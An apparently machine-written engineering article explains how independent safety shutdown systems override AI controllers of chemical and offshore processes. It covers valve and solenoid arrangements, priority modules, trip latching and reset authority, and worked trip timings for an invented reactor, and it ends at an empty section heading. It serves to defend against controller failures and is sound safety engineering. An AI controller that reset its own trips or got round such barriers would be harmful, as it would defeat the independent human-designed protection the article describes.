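# Independent Safety Shutdown Systems for AI-Controlled Industrial Processes

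## Control functions, safety functions and AI controllers

An independent safety shutdown system stops all or part of a hazardous industrial process when a measurement shows that the process has become dangerous. It has its own sensors and logic, and it acts regardless of what the plant's ordinary control system is commanding. Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms have relied on such systems for decades. For most of that time, the ordinary control system consisted of simple feedback loops supervised by human operators. Companies and researchers have begun to use machine-learned models for this control, both in simulation and on real plants, so the shutdown system must also protect against the models' mistakes.

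### The plant and its two kinds of function

The example from here on is an invented reactor with invented figures. An exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, takes place in a tank. Fresh reactant enters through a feed valve, and cooling water in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The plant runs the reactor at 90 °C. A hotter reaction goes faster and gives off more heat, and from 130 °C upwards the jacket cannot remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. The temperature and pressure then keep rising, which chemists call a runaway. Well before that point, at 110 °C, a separate system closes the feed valve and opens an emergency cooling line.

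The control function keeps a process in its desired operating range. Here it measures the temperature, compares it with the 90 °C setpoint and adjusts the cooling-water valve. Most such loops are very simple. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant with eight of them. Once a minute, each loop computes an output u = b + K·e + I, where b is the normal output, e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K is a fixed gain, and I is a running sum of past gaps that removes any lasting error. Engineers do not normally build control functions to a safety standard.

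A safety function's only task is to bring the process to a safe state, or keep it there, when it detects a dangerous condition. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, draw it as a chain of three parts. Pressure sensors on a vessel feed a programmable safety controller, which uses an if-then rule to close a shutdown valve. The valve is the final element, the device that physically acts on the process. In a process plant, the sensors, logic and final elements together make up the safety instrumented system. Engineers call it a trip when the function acts, and the measured value that triggers it is the trip limit, 110 °C in the invented reactor. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the function.

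A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot develop, and it depends on the process. In the invented reactor, the feed fuels the reaction, so the trip shuts off the feed. The reaction in *OperAItor* instead absorbs heat, and the plant has to warm the reactor to about 63 °C. A trip at about 75 °C stops the heating and starts emergency cooling. When the pressure gets too high, Vyas and Mercangöz's safety logic first cuts the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running, because the incoming material helps absorb heat. It restricts the feed only if the pressure keeps rising. Copying the trip action from one reactor to the other could therefore make the hazard worse.

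Safety functions are one type of barrier, the industry's term for a measure that prevents an accident or limits the harm it does. Fire-fighting equipment and rules that keep people out of danger zones are also barriers. *§ 8 Safety functions*, a regulation of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), requires offshore facilities to have functions that detect abnormal conditions, keep them from developing into accidents and limit the damage. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* also requires the process safety system to be able to operate independently of other systems.

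### Why control and safety are separate

A control function runs continuously, and engineers retune and extend it to get more out of the plant. A safety function may do nothing for months and then has to work when it is needed. This difference is one reason to keep the two apart, but the main reason is that control functions fail. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published a booklet of real cases since 1995. The current edition, *Out of control* (2003), traces incidents to obvious and preventable defects in control systems. HSE's *Control systems* adds that a control failure can itself place a demand on a protective system.

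If one system did both jobs, the fault that drove the temperature up could also disable the shutdown. Suppose the temperature sensor of the invented reactor starts to read too low. The loop responds by closing the cooling-water valve, the reactor heats up, and the control system goes on showing a normal temperature. A safety function with a sensor of its own still registers the rise. Vyas and Mercangöz reproduce this kind of fault by shifting the pressure reading that reaches the control loops by 1.2 bar, while the safety logic reads the true simulated pressure. (A real plant has no access to the "true" pressure, only to a second sensor that can fail in its own way.)

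The fullest account of this philosophy as it applies to AI comes from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, which wrote a report for Havtil in December 2024. In it Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, observe that approval in the oil, gas and maritime sectors assumes that control functions will fail from time to time. They set out four strategies for living with software that may go wrong:

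1. Independent control functions. Some operations have no safe way to stop. A drilling rig that holds its position over a well with computer-controlled thrusters would drift off if the thrusters shut down, so a second control function has to stand ready to take over from the first.
2. Independent safety functions with higher authority. These shut the process down. Higher authority means that the safety function's command prevails at the final element whatever the controller commands.
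3. Operational restrictions. These accept that the failure may happen and reduce the harm, most simply by keeping people away while the operation runs.
4. Control functions built to high integrity. Here the control function itself has to be good enough, because no barrier could reduce the risk sufficiently if it failed in the worst way. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars work like this.

Building a control function to high integrity is by far the most demanding of the four. It requires certified operating systems and a rigorous development process, which suppliers can usually afford only by spreading the cost over many identical products. Norwegian offshore suppliers combine the other three. Markussen and colleagues expect that these will often also be a far easier way to manage AI than showing that an AI system is safe on its own.

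The safety function with higher authority can be automatic or manual. An automatic function trips on readings from its own sensors, while a manual one relies on an operator to notice a problem and press the button in time. The automatic form supports a stronger safety argument. If the measured quantities are enough to describe the safe operating range, it will trip whether a worn valve, a programming error or a neural network has driven the process out of that range. The manual form depends on what the operator can see and understand, and a learned controller tends to make both harder. Markussen and colleagues therefore point out that using AI in a control function may require a plant to replace manual activation with automatic activation, which needs more sensors and more complex safety logic.

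### Three forms of AI controller

An AI controller is a control function whose commands or setpoints come from a machine-learned model. The AI controllers now in use or under test differ mainly in how directly the model controls the valves.

The AI controller closest to the process is a learned policy that moves the valves itself. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a rule that maps the state of the process to a command. Reinforcement learning searches by trial, usually on a simulator, for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. Each step of operation adds a penalty for, say, deviation from the target or energy use. Engineers specify the penalties rather than the rule itself, so a trip limit affects the policy only as far as the penalties or an added constraint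 reflect it.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR ran a distillation column this way for 35 days in January and February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), the policy set valves that operators had previously moved by hand because conventional control loops could not cope with sudden changes in the weather. The companies trained the policy on a simulator, compared its outputs with past and live plant data, and kept the existing interlocks (the plant's automatic protective actions). Yokogawa (2025) reports that several such agents directly control acid gas removal at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that they initially cut the use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, by 10% to 15%. The developers integrated these agents with the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions.

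A learned optimiser can also work one level above the valve controls, choosing setpoints and leaving conventional loops to reach them. In the invented reactor, it would choose the temperature, and the old loop would still work the cooling valve. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case, the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the optimiser switches two combined heat and power units and a boiler each off or to one of two fixed setpoints, and charges or discharges a heat store. Local controllers still run the pumps and valves. If the temperature of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the older rule-based control takes over as a fallback controller until the temperature returns to that range. The network ran stably, but the optimiser performed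 markedly worse than in simulation.

The newest form is a language model that supervises conventional control loops, much as a shift operator does. It reads alarms and trends, works out what has probably failed, and then starts a standby pump, lowers the throughput or changes a setpoint. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that a language model is unsuitable as a direct controller because its output is partly random and may name equipment that does not exist, propose something the plant cannot do or ignore a valve's limits. In *OperAItor*, the language model can send only commands from a fixed list, and it can neither change a trip limit nor bypass any of the plant's 11 interlocks. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the model similarly picks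 the target compositions for a simulated distillation column, while the control loops beneath it stay unchanged.

Most of this work is still simulation, but *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language model that is allowed to change setpoints on a working plant for very dry air, which several research groups use daily. Each command must pass a command gate, which is fixed code that checks the permitted range, the step size and the time since the last change, among other things. Some researchers let a language model run the control loop itself, and *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports trials of this on a physical greenhouse testbed.

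Much industrial AI falls outside the definition of an AI controller. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that only advise. They recommend operating conditions at plants in Germany and Belgium, and operators review each recommendation before acting on it. But Evonik is also working on sending the results to the plant's control systems automatically, and once it does, the same model becomes an AI controller that writes setpoints. Language models that write control programs are another borderline case. In the sorting station that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built for *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, agents generate and check the program, but an ordinary deterministic program then runs the conveyor and the robot.

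### What testing can show, and who has to prove what

No one can test these controllers exhaustively, which is true of most software. Markussen and colleagues give the reasons without reference to AI. There are too many possible inputs, and the order in which they arrive also matters. The monitoring module in *OperAItor*, for instance, reads 42 signals. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10^42 combinations, without counting the different sequences. Testing can therefore find faults but cannot show that none remain. Years of trouble-free operation cannot show this either, because a new combination may still occur, and there is no agreed method for calculating how likely that is.

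Trained models are harder to review than ordinary programs, whose code can be compared with a specification. Myklebust and colleagues note that a trained model is specified only indirectly, through data that may be incomplete, and that its developers may be unable to explain the result. Plants record plenty of normal operation but few faults and accidents, so the data are scarcest for the conditions that precede a trip. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once proves less than it would for a conventional controller. Vyas and colleagues warn that suppliers can alter cloud-hosted language models without notice, which means a model may change after it has been tested. They advise plants to fix the version and replay a set of recorded faults at every update.

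Markussen and colleagues do not think that AI fundamentally changes the problem in most cases. They see a learned controller that drives a process into danger as another case of software doing so, and think the existing strategies still apply. The argument is good for an automatic trip with its own sensors, because the trip does not depend on why the controller went wrong, but it is weaker wherever a person has to spot the error.

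The same reasoning explains why the burden of proof differs so much between the two layers. Developers of a safety function must demonstrate that it meets a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. The standards prescribe strict methods for specifying, designing and testing the software, but do not require developers to calculate how often it will fail. The accepted practice is to treat failures of software developed this way as negligible compared with random hardware failures. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification, which also covers the operating system and communication software, is open to criticism. A trained model used in a safety function would have to meet all these requirements. The logic of a safety function is usually simple, so the extra complexity of AI would also bring little benefit, and Markussen and colleagues do not expect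 AI in such functions in the near future.

Suppliers must test a control function but are otherwise quite free to choose their hardware, operating system and methods, although they may claim only modest reliability for it. The owner of the invented reactor could replace the old temperature loop with any of the three forms of AI controller and would still have to prove only the 110 °C trip to the full standard. This freedom depends on having an independent barrier. Markussen and colleagues expect that plants will be limited in where they can safely use AI, even for control, if no mechanism can detect danger independently of the AI.

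## How the safety function overrides the controller

A plant owner can leave an AI controller largely unproven only if the safety function's command overrides the controller's whenever they conflict. Whether it does depends on how wires, air lines and valves connect both systems to the process, not on the quality of the controller.

### The order of authority

Suppose the AI controller of the invented reactor asks for the feed valve to open fully. Vyas and Mercangöz write down the stages through which such a request passes on its way to the process. In slightly simplified form they are:

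u_safe = S(u_req, q)

u_act = F(u_safe, f)

Here u_req is the request the control system sends, q records which trips are active, and f describes the condition of the equipment. The safety logic, S, passes the request on unchanged unless an active trip concerns this valve. In that case, S replaces the request with a value that the designers fixed in advance, here 0% open. F represents the physical equipment, which turns the command into an actual valve position. A healthy valve closes fully, but one stuck at 60% open stays there.

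While a trip is active, u_safe does not depend on u_req, so the safety logic does not have to check whether the request is sensible. A supervisor that works through setpoints can change only u_req.

This holds only if every path from the controller to the valve runs through S. If the safety system instead sent a "close" message to the control system, the outcome would depend on the control software. The override therefore has to happen downstream of the control system, as close to the valve as possible.

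### Valves, air and electric power

Many control valves are moved by compressed air. The controller sends an electrical signal to a positioner, a device on the valve that sets the air pressure in the actuator, and the air pushes the valve open against a spring. To let the safety system override the controller, engineers put a solenoid valve (a small, electrically operated valve) in the air line between the positioner and the actuator. IEC (2003) describes this as the normal arrangement for a shared valve, in its guidance on IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. When the safety system trips, the solenoid valve shuts off the positioner's air and vents the actuator, so the spring closes the valve even if the controller is still signaling it to open fully.

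This override works against a wrong command but not a jammed valve. A feed valve that jams open overfeeds the reactor, which creates a demand on the safety function, and then cannot close when the trip comes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), India's unchanged adoption of the standard's first edition, therefore rules out sharing a device whose failure would cause a demand, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. IEC calculates the accident rate of such a design by adding the shared valve's rate of dangerous failures to the accident rate from all other causes, because the safety function does not reduce the valve's contribution. A single shared valve is hard to justify even at SIL 1, the lowest grade, and IEC expects separate valves from SIL 2 upwards.

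The usual separate design puts a shutdown valve in the same pipe as the control valve. Liquid flows only if both are open, so closing the shutdown valve stops the feed whatever the control valve's position. When the safety function has to start a flow, its valve goes in a parallel pipe instead. The invented reactor's emergency cooling line has its own valve and runs parallel to the ordinary cooling-water line, so the controller cannot block it by closing the ordinary valve. Plants can also fit the control valve with a safety solenoid, so that a trip closes both valves in the feed pipe.

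The solenoid needs electricity, so the designer has to choose what happens when the power fails. In the most common design, called de-energise-to-trip, the safety system supplies current to the solenoid continuously and trips by cutting it, so a broken cable or dead power supply has the same effect as a trip. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines and plants, points out that this design is the dominant practice but not a requirement of the standard, which has been in its second edition since 2016. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary shutdown, and the first edition already required designers to specify how many of these spurious trips they would accept.

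A spring can open a cooling valve without power, but some safety equipment, such as a cooling pump, needs power to start. In the energise-to-trip circuits that operate such equipment, a broken cable has no effect until the safety function is needed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore requires the circuit to detect its own breaks, for example with a constant pilot current too weak to operate the device. It also requires a back-up supply and an alarm or other means of detecting lost power. IEC recommends separate wiring for these circuits because someone working on the control cables could otherwise disable the safety function without noticing. It also suggests a local, manual way of reaching the safe state.

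### Priority logic in nuclear plants

In a nuclear plant, several systems may send commands to the same pump or valve. According to *Digital Instrumentation and Controls DI&C-ISG-04* (2007), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a priority module receives commands from safety and non-safety sources and passes the one with the highest priority to the device. Safety commands that direct the device to a safe state must override all others. Once a protective action has begun, no command or failure from outside the module's own safety division (one of several separate sets of safety equipment) may interrupt it. Ordinary operator stations may also control safety equipment, but only through a priority module.

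The safety argument now also depends on the module's own logic. The NRC wants developers to test every possible combination of inputs, and every possible sequence if the module's response depends on what happened before. Applicants must justify leaving out any sequences. A module with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so a test can cover all of them. Such exhaustive testing is not feasible for the AI controllers upstream. The NRC also says that engineers should be able to change the module's permanent memory only by removing and replacing the memory device. It closed the interim guidance containing these recommendations in July 2023 and incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152.

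The designs differ in what a wrong controller command can still do after a trip:

| Design | Effect of a wrong command after the trip | What can still defeat the trip |
|---|---|---|
| "Close" message to the control software | Can hold the valve open | Any serious fault in the control system |
| Shared control valve with a safety solenoid | None at this valve | A jammed valve, which may also have caused the demand |
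| Separate shutdown valve in series | Moves the control valve but does not restore the flow | A jammed or leaking shutdown valve |
| Priority module | None while the safe-state command stands | An error in the module's logic, or a jammed device |

Of the four designs, only the one that sends a message to the control software leaves the controller able to affect the flow. The other three protect equally well against a bad command, so the choice between them depends on hardware faults. Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a separate valve to a shared one. However, it makes checking that nobody has accidentally built the message-based design more important, for instance by routing a trip through the control system to save a cable.

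### Latching and reset

Once a successful trip has cooled the reactor to 109 °C, the temperature no longer exceeds the limit that triggered the trip. If the safety function then released the feed valve, the AI controller's command for full feed would take effect again and drive the temperature back to 110 °C. The plant would cycle between the two states, and each cycle would place another demand on the same valves.

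The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires trips to latch, meaning that once a safety instrumented system has put the process in a safe state, the system must keep it there until a reset, unless otherwise stated in the specification. IEC adds that restarting should normally require a manual action by the operator. Some plants use a reset switch in the control room, and others fit the solenoid with a latching handle. Designers can also set a separate threshold for the reset. The high-temperature trip that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate accepts a reset request only once the reactor is more than 3 °C below the trip limit.

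A latch protects against the controller only if the controller cannot reset it. The NRC allows a reset from outside the safety division only if the safety system has all the information and logic needed to determine independently that its action has worked. If that decision requires an operator's judgement, no outside source may reset the function. Under this rule, the hypothetical reactor's AI controller should not be able to reset the safety function, because the function can detect that the temperature has fallen but cannot determine whether the model that caused the rise will do the same thing again.

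People also need a way to trip the plant themselves. The Bureau of Indian Standards text normally requires a manual device, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final elements without going through the safety system's logic. An "override" button on the AI controller's own screen is not a substitute. Markussen and colleagues note that a manual override in software running on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent barrier, whatever caused the problem.

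### A trip of the reactor, second by second

The invented reactor now has a separate feed shutdown valve that springs closed and an emergency cooling valve that springs open. The AI controller has mistakenly opened the feed control valve all the way and closed the ordinary cooling-water valve, and the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C per second. The sensor reading lags 2 seconds behind the real temperature, and the shutdown valve takes 5 seconds to close.

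| Time after reaching 110 °C | Real temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 110.0 °C | The reactor reaches the trip limit. |
| 2 s | 111.0 °C | The sensor reading reaches 110 °C. |
| 2.5 s | 111.3 °C | The safety logic cuts the current to both solenoids. |
| 3 s | 111.5 °C | The air vents. The shutdown valve starts to close and the emergency cooling valve starts to open. |
| 8 s | 114.0 °C | The feed stops. |
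| 28 s | 119.0 °C | The temperature peaks and begins to fall. |
| 10 min | 95.0 °C | The temperature is well below the limit, and the latch still holds both valves. |

The temperature keeps rising after the feed stops because the reactant already in the tank continues to react. The table assumes that the temperature rises by 0.5 °C per second for 8 seconds, and that this rate then falls evenly to zero over the next 20 seconds as the emergency cooling takes effect. The peak is therefore 110 + 0.5 × 8 + ½ × 0.5 × 20 = 119 °C, which is 11 °C below the runaway temperature. The AI controller may keep requesting 100% feed throughout these ten minutes, but the actual feed is zero from the eighth second onwards.

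With a valve that needs 30 seconds to close, the same calculation gives 131.5 °C. The safety command would have overridden the controller, but the reactor would still have run away. IEC therefore considers it insufficient to specify that a trip shall "shut off" a flow. The designer has to know how far the flow must fall and how quickly. In some heating duties, bringing the flow below 10% within a minute may be enough, while other cases need a tight shut-off within seconds.

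The result also depends on how fast the controller can make the temperature rise. The old temperature loop moved only the cooling-water valve, but a learned policy that also controls the feed valve can use both to raise the temperature. If that doubled the rate to 1 °C per second, the peak would be 128 °C with the original fast valve, which leaves almost no margin. The override works the same way with any type of controller, but it must act faster when the controller can raise the temperature faster. An owner who gives the controller more valves therefore has to repeat this calculation.

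### What a trip leaves alone

The safety function can override the controller, but it still needs working equipment to carry out its commands. In one fault that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, a vent valve gradually loses capacity until it can open only 20%. The pressure trip commands it to open fully, but it stays at 20%. The same trip also opens a second, separate outlet, so pressure relief does not depend on one valve. IEC likewise recommends considering different kinds of action against the same hazard, such as shutting off both the product stream and the steam when the pressure is high. Even a working shutdown valve can fail to stop the flow if someone has left open a hand valve on a bypass pipe around it.

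A trip also acts only on the equipment that the designers connected to it, which in the invented reactor is the feed shutdown valve and the emergency cooling valve. The AI controller can still slow the stirrer, close the ordinary cooling-water valve or pump the tank's contents into the next vessel. Only six of the 11 trips in *OperAItor* stop the plant. The others leave much of it running under the ordinary control loops and their supervisor.

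The safety function is deliberately narrow. IEC advises designers to separate the actions that prevent the hazard from those that are merely useful, such as easing a later restart, because each addition makes it harder to show that the function is reliable enough. Using an AI controller is a good reason to decide more carefully what the function includes, but not necessarily to include more. For every pump and valve that the controller still operates after a trip, someone has to check whether any command could undo the safe state. For example, if slowing the stirrer lets hot spots form in the tank, the safety function should include the stirrer.

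States that are safe individually can also be hazardous in combination. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for a list of such states, and one of its examples is several vessels releasing gas into the same flare system at once. Separate controllers on separate units would rarely cause several trips in the same minute, but one AI controller that sets the targets for all the units could do so with a single bad decision. A plant that centralises its control in this way should not assume that its old estimate of simultaneous trips still holds.

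### Processes that cannot simply stop

The overrides described so far require a safe value that the safety logic can substitute for the controller's request, and some processes have none. One example is dynamic positioning, the thruster control that keeps a drilling rig over its well. Markussen and colleagues add ballasting, which adjusts the water in the rig's tanks to keep it stable. The crew can switch off a faulty control function, but a person or another system must keep positioning and balancing the rig. The NRC gives the smaller example of an isolation valve in a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater line, which must be open in some circumstances and closed in others, so no fixed command is always safe.

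Such a process needs an independent control function that can produce a continuous stream of suitable commands from whatever state the AI controller has left the process in. This is much harder than cutting the current to a solenoid. Markussen and colleagues see activation as a weak point because it often depends on the operator, as a manual trip does. If the back-up also works by hand, they ask whether a person can handle it under all operating conditions. For example, a joystick that is adequate in calm water may be of little use in a storm.

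If no back-up could take over soon enough, the control function must be built to high integrity. IEC mentions burner control and turbine speed control as possible cases in the process industry, where the protection systems do not cover every way the control can fail. This requirement is hard for an AI controller to meet. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows general-purpose logic controllers to be used for SIL 2 functions based on previous use, but excludes artificial intelligence from this allowance.

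Most chemical plants have a safe state, but some can reach it only by shutting down in a certain order. Perez explains that a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that an abrupt halt can let them escape. Cutting all power to the hypothetical reactor would stop the feed, but it could also stop the stirrer and cooling pumps while the remaining reactant kept giving off heat. Safety standards for machinery similarly distinguish between cutting power immediately and making a controlled stop before cutting it. Perez's warning applies more to a whole plant than to a single trip, which is often one quick action. For example, IEC describes a safety function that closes a reactor's inlet valves when the pressure is high.

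If shutdown steps must happen in a particular order, the specification has to state that order and the safety logic has to carry it out. If the AI controller performed one of the steps, such as keeping the coolant flowing while the safety system closed the feed, the safe state would again depend on the AI controller. A required order is also hard to combine with de-energise-to-trip, because a power failure releases every solenoid at once. The designers then have to show that the simultaneous action is also safe, or give the sequence its own power supply. If the shutdown needs a sequence, IEC allows the emergency stop button to act through the safety logic instead of bypassing it.

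Restarting is also hazardous because it returns control of the valves to the AI controller while the plant is in an unusual state. If the operator resets the trip when the reactor has cooled to 60 °C and the controller is still requesting full feed, the cool reaction uses up little of the incoming reactant, and the rest builds up in the reactor. When the temperature recovers, the accumulated reactant gives off far more heat than the reactor produces in normal operation.

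Conventional loops have known remedies for this problem. The loops in Vyas and Mercangöz stop adding to their running sum of past errors once the output reaches its limit, and they recalculate the sum on the return from manual to automatic control so that the valve does not jump. A learned policy has no such remedy unless its developers add one, and its training may never have included a plant that had just tripped. A language model may have left commands in a queue. Perez argues that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. A sensible restart procedure would empty the queue and set the feed request to zero before anyone operates the reset. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the specification to cover restarting and recognises that start-up may need additional safety functions.

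Markussen and colleagues expect the difficult cases to become more common. As companies automate more of their operations, control functions that nobody now classes as safety-critical become critical in practice, and unwanted conditions become harder to detect without relying on the software itself. They warn that the petroleum industry is moving into a "grey area", where safety depends on complex functions that must work continuously, as it does in aviation and on the railways. An offshore supplier may still be building these as ordinary control functions because nobody has classified them as safety functions.

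This would happen without AI, although AI can make it worse. An override acts only when a measurement triggers it. Markussen and colleagues advise the industry to look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently of the AI.

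## How the safety function detects a dangerous state

The hypothetical reactor's override acts when a temperature sensor reads 110 °C. A hazard study determines both the choice of temperature as the trip variable and the 110 °C threshold. The study starts with the event to be prevented and works back to something an instrument can measure.

### From a feared event to a trip limit

Engineers usually carry out this study twice. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the IEC's guidance, they make a first assessment once they have a flow diagram of the process, because a safety system takes a long time to design. They make the final one when the detailed pipe and instrument drawings are ready, generally with a formal procedure such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure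 or temperature were too high or too low. The team has to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance errors, manual operation and the loss of services such as power or cooling water.

The hazard in the reactor is a runaway reaction that bursts the tank. Lost cooling, excess feed or a wrong command could all cause it, and each would raise the temperature first, so temperature is a good variable for the trip. The trip limit has to lie outside the normal operating range and below the value at which the hazard develops, with an allowance for measurement error and the system's response time. That puts the limit somewhere between 90 °C and 130 °C.

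The study should end in a statement precise enough to build the safety function from. The guidance gives the example of closing a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. The choice of measured variable matters as much as the numbers. The guidance warns against relying on a level sensor to back up a pressure sensor, because the pressure may already have exceeded what the vessel can withstand by the time the level reads high.

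### Process safety time

The IEC defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, divides it into the time before the reading reaches the trip limit and the time after. The safety function can use only the second part, the available response time.

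A speaker on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the official definition only partly helpful for setting response times and describes a draft that adds a "maximum equipment response time". Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts timing at the trip limit instead of at the original failure, because nobody may be able to say when that failure began. This is a sensible choice for AI controllers, because the moment the temperature passes 110 °C is clear even when a learned policy has been steering slightly wrong for two days with no clear moment of failure.

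The response time used for the safety function has to be its worst case. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, says the system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* is the longest delay between the sensor activating and the valve or other actuator reaching its safe position, even with errors or failures in the safety function. For the reactor, the time has to be counted until the temperature stops rising, which happens some time after the valve has closed.

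Gould works through a real case at a UK refinery. The plant cools hot steam to 230 °C by spraying water into it, and the steam then enters old pipes with a design temperature of 280 °C. In a simulation where all the spray water fails, the steam passes 280 °C after 6 seconds and 400 °C after 3 minutes 47 seconds. The pipe wall heats up more slowly and reaches 280 °C after 5 minutes 6 seconds. A trip set at a steam temperature of 400 °C therefore has 1 minute 19 seconds to work before the wall reaches its design temperature. Gould estimates that the trip needs 15 to 60 seconds, mostly for the sensor to respond inside its protective metal sleeve and for an 18-inch valve to close.

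If only part of the spray water fails, the steam levels off at 393 °C and never reaches that trip limit, but it would still overheat the old pipe after 6 minutes 56 seconds. Gould therefore adds a second trip at 280 °C with a five-minute delay. During the delay, the control system can increase the remaining spray and avoid a shutdown. If it fails, 1 minute 12 seconds remain for the trip to act before the pipe overheats.

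The calculation assumes that the controller does nothing to help and that the remaining spray valve stays where it is. But a controller can also make things worse. If it waited four minutes and then closed that valve, the steam would soon pass 400 °C and set off the instant trip, but the pipe wall would already be hot from the first four minutes. Neither simulation covers this sequence, so the trip might have less time to act than in either of them. An engineer assessing the plant for an AI controller would have to add such cases.

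### The condition that covers any controller

An automatic trip protects against every possible controller if two conditions hold. First, the measured variables must describe the safe operating range, which is the condition Markussen and colleagues set for automatic activation. Second, the shutdown must keep the plant out of danger whatever state the plant is in when it reaches the trip limit, and whatever the controller commanded before.

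The shutdown has to work from every state the plant may be in when it triggers. A tank at 110 °C, for example, may hold a little unreacted material or a lot, and the shutdown has to cope with both. Control theorists use a method called backward reachability, which starts from the dangerous states and calculates backwards to find all the states from which the back-up can no longer avoid them. The back-up has to take over before the plant enters any of those states. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) cites earlier work that used the method to decide when a safety controller should replace an unverified one. The paper's own design keeps the unverified controller in charge under a supervisor, with a fallback. It guarantees only a probability of staying safe, because the systems it covers are partly random.

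Most plants have no model good enough for such a calculation over all their states. A simpler form puts an upper bound on how far the temperature can go:

peak = trip limit + fastest rise × response time

Here the response time runs until the temperature stops rising. The formula assumes that the temperature rises at its fastest rate throughout, so it gives a safe overestimate of the peak temperature. In the earlier second-by-second example, the temperature rose by at most 0.5 °C per second and stopped rising after 28 seconds, so the formula gives 110 + 0.5 × 28 = 124 °C. The more detailed calculation gave 119 °C.

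A larger version of the invented reactor has the same temperature limits but slower equipment, so the shutdown needs 2 minutes to stop the temperature rise after the reading reaches 110 °C. The old control loop moves only the cooling-water valve. At worst, it closes the valve, which heats the reactor by 2 °C per minute. The temperature then peaks at 110 + 2 × 2 = 114 °C, well below the 130 °C at which the reaction runs away.

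The owner then installs an AI controller that also moves the feed valve. The controller could cool the tank and open the feed fully, so that unreacted material builds up as in a careless restart, and then shut off the cooling water. If this sequence can raise the temperature by 12 °C per minute, the peak is 110 + 12 × 2 = 134 °C, and the reactor runs away even though the sensor, logic and valves all worked as designed.

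One fix is to lower the trip limit to 100 °C, which brings the peak down to 124 °C. Another is to leave the limit at 110 °C and physically limit how fast any valve setting can raise the temperature. For example, a plate with a small hole in the feed pipe caps the flow, and a mechanical stop keeps the cooling-water valve from closing completely. If these measures hold the fastest rise to 4 °C per minute, the peak is 118 °C.

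| Arrangement | Trip limit | Fastest rise | Peak after a 2-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old loop | 110 °C | 2 °C/min | 114 °C |
| AI controller, nothing else changed | 110 °C | 12 °C/min | 134 °C (runaway) |
| AI controller, lower trip limit | 100 °C | 12 °C/min | 124 °C |
| AI controller, physical limits on the valves | 110 °C | 4 °C/min | 118 °C |

Both repairs work in theory, but the lower trip limit leaves little margin for wear. Response times grow as valves begin to stick and deposits build up on sensors. Dearden suggests allowing for growth of 2% a year for sensors and valves in clean service. After ten years, without compounding, the 2-minute response time becomes 2.4 minutes. The peak temperature is then 100 + 12 × 2.4 = 128.8 °C with the lower trip limit and 119.6 °C with the physical limits.

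A common rule of thumb is that the response time should be less than half the available time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary because it doesn't account for the equipment or how long it has to last, but the rule gives the same ranking. If the temperature rises at 12 °C per minute, a 2-minute response would need a trip limit below 82 °C, which is lower than the reactor's normal operating temperature of 90 °C. With a limit of 100 °C, harmless fluctuations would also trip the plant more often. The physical limits are the better fix here, although they leave the controller less freedom in normal operation. Someone also has to check that the 4 °C per minute figure still holds after reactant has built up slowly over several hours.

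The owner has to set the trip limit from what the actuators can do to the process, in any combination and order. A restriction in the AI controller's own software is not enough, because the limit has to protect against any command that reaches the valves. Plant records are not enough either, because ten years of data may contain no temperature rise faster than 2 °C per minute only for an old control loop that never moved the feed valve.

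Automatic actions that begin before the trip need a similar calculation. *RISK* (2026) examines a cyberattack on a boiler in a simulator built with a real plant's control programs, safety logic and operating records. When the water level in the steam drum crossed the alarm threshold, the recovery procedure immediately reduced the firing and increased the feedwater. The attack had not interfered with the detection or the recovery, but the alarm threshold left too little time for the recovery to work. The level still reached the trip limit, which left the protection system enough time to shut the boiler down.

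### What the sensors miss

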